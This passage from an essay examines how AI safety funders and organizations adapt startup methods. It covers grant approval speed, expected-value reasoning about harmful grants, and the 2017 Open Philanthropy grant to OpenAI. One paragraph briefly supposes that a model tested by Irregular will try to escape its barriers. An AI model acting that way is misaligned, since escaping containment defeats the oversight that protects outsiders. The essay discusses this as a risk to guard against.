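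The funders' review can be limited too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can vet the opportunities. A typical Coefficient Giving grant in this field now needs active approval from one person besides its main investigator. The organization took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

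That speed seems reasonable for an institute of mathematicians. It would be much riskier for a project that tests whether models can break into computers, because a mistake could harm people who have nothing to do with the grant.

### Which mistakes they can correct

| Organization | What it took from startups | How a mistake could affect outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Form, and the method for its website | A reader follows bad career advice |
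| Coefficient Giving | Funding | A grant supports work that backfires |
| Goodfire | Funding and form | A lab trusts a faulty reading of its model |
| Irregular | Funding and form | A model enters another company's systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | Form, without shares | Officials overlook a dangerous ability |
| MIRI | A hits-based donor | Researchers or officials follow a mistaken theory |

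80,000 Hours can safely revise a quiz or an article after seeing how people use it, though it cannot undo a year that someone spent in the wrong job. Irregular cannot wait to see how its tests go, because it needs to assume that a model will try to escape, and it needs to check the barriers before switching the model on. An organization can therefore use the startup method for its website and safety engineering for its experiments without contradicting itself.

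### When a grant does harm

A venture investor can lose only the money invested, but a grant can do far more damage than the money spent on it, so a harmful grant needs different treatment from one that merely fails. If the $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths also had a 1% chance of causing 50,000, its expected benefit would fall from 500 lives to zero. Across 20 independent grants of this kind, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 18%.

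An AI safety grant could do harm by funding research that makes models more capable, or by lending credibility to a reckless company. Coefficient Giving says its staff consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and look for projects whose worst case is "acceptable". They also forecast the results of grants and check the forecasts later. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2016 essay, also rejected deception and coercion, even in pursuit of an important goal.

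These rules are sensible, but Coefficient Giving decides what is acceptable, and other people may bear the harm. Its CEO's letter links faster approval to lower-risk grants, while its later account of speeding up emphasizes grants that are "clearly above our bar", meaning those with a high expected return. Such a grant can still have a terrible worst case. The funder's public list of disappointments includes only projects that achieved too little, and none that it says did harm, so it does not resolve this concern.

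One remedy would be to have someone who did not recommend the grant describe its worst case, and to require a slower review if that case involves serious harm to outsiders. Most grants could still move quickly. Karnofsky argues in his essay that decisions made by compromise tend to be defensible but rarely exceptional, which is a reason to resist adding more reviewers. This is a good argument for letting one enthusiast choose which ideas to support, but a weaker one for letting the same person judge the danger.

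In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. It hoped the grant would give it influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Critics can argue that the money and endorsement helped a company that later sped up the AI race. Defenders can answer that OpenAI had wealthy backers anyway and that having a cautious director was worthwhile. Nobody knows what would have happened without the grant, so even in hindsight it is hard to say whether it succeeded, failed or did harm.
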